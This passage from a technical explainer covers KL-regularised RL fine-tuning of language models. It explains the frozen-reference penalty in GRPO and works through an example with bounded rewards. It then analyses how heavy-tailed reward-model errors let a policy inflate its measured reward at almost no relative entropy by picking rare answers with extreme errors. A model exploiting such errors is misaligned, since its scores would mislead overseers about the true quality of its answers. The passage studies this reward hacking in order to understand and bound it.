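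Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from where it began. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) gives GRPO's objective with a relative-entropy penalty towards a frozen copy of the model. For a single prompt, this is the fixed-temperature problem with a non-uniform reference distribution, so the best policy multiplies the frozen model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/T) and then normalises. (Machine learning papers usually write β for the strength of the penalty, which is T here and not the inverse temperature.)

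Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the starting model is right 20% of the time, and T = 0.5. The best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e² ≈ 7.4 before normalising, which raises accuracy to 65% at a relative entropy of 0.47 nats. All correct answers gain by the same factor, so a solution that was three times as common as another remains so. Without the penalty, every way of dividing the same total probability among correct answers would score equally, which allows training to favour the most common one.

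However, the penalty doesn't keep entropy high if the starting model is already nearly certain, and it limits how much the model can learn. Petrenko and colleagues note that some developers have dropped it for this reason, and that others periodically replace the frozen copy with the current model. Replacing the copy weakens the penalty considerably. If training found the exact optimum each time, k rounds at temperature T would give the same result as one round at T/k, because the exponential factors multiply.

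### When reward errors have heavy tails

A small relative entropy doesn't always mean a small change in measured reward. In many applications, the reward comes from a second model that predicts, with some error, how people would rate an answer. Suppose the measured reward is the answer's true quality plus an error that is independent of the quality under the starting model. Suppose also that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution.

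The table shows the results for a trained model that behaves like the starting model, except that with a small probability ε = 1/√t it picks an answer whose error is above t. The last column gives the largest increase that would be possible at the same relative entropy if the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold t | Probability ε | Relative entropy (nats) | Increase in measured reward | Largest increase with normal errors |
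|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1% | 0.128 | 200 | 0.51 |
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | 0.020 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 | 20,000 | 0.07 |

As t grows, the relative entropy falls towards zero while the measured reward grows without limit. The answers are no better on average, because the model selects them only for their errors. The partition function Z_q is infinite at every temperature in this example, so no strength of penalty gives a best policy or prevents the problem. An entropy floor wouldn't help either, because the model's behaviour barely changes.

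Bounded rewards rule out such large increases. If every reward is between 0 and 1, as with a checker that marks answers right or wrong, a relative entropy of 0.003 nats can raise the average by at most 0.04. Limiting the scores of a reward model has a similar effect. A model with a maximum answer length has only finitely many possible answers, so its measured reward can't grow without limit. However, the largest error among so many answers could still be very large.

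The calculation shows what a relative-entropy limit permits, but it doesn't predict what training will find. In the last row of the table, the starting model produces an answer with such an extreme error about once in 10¹⁶ attempts, so ordinary sampling would almost never find one. The danger is greater if small changes to an answer gradually increase the error, because training can then reach the extreme through those changes.
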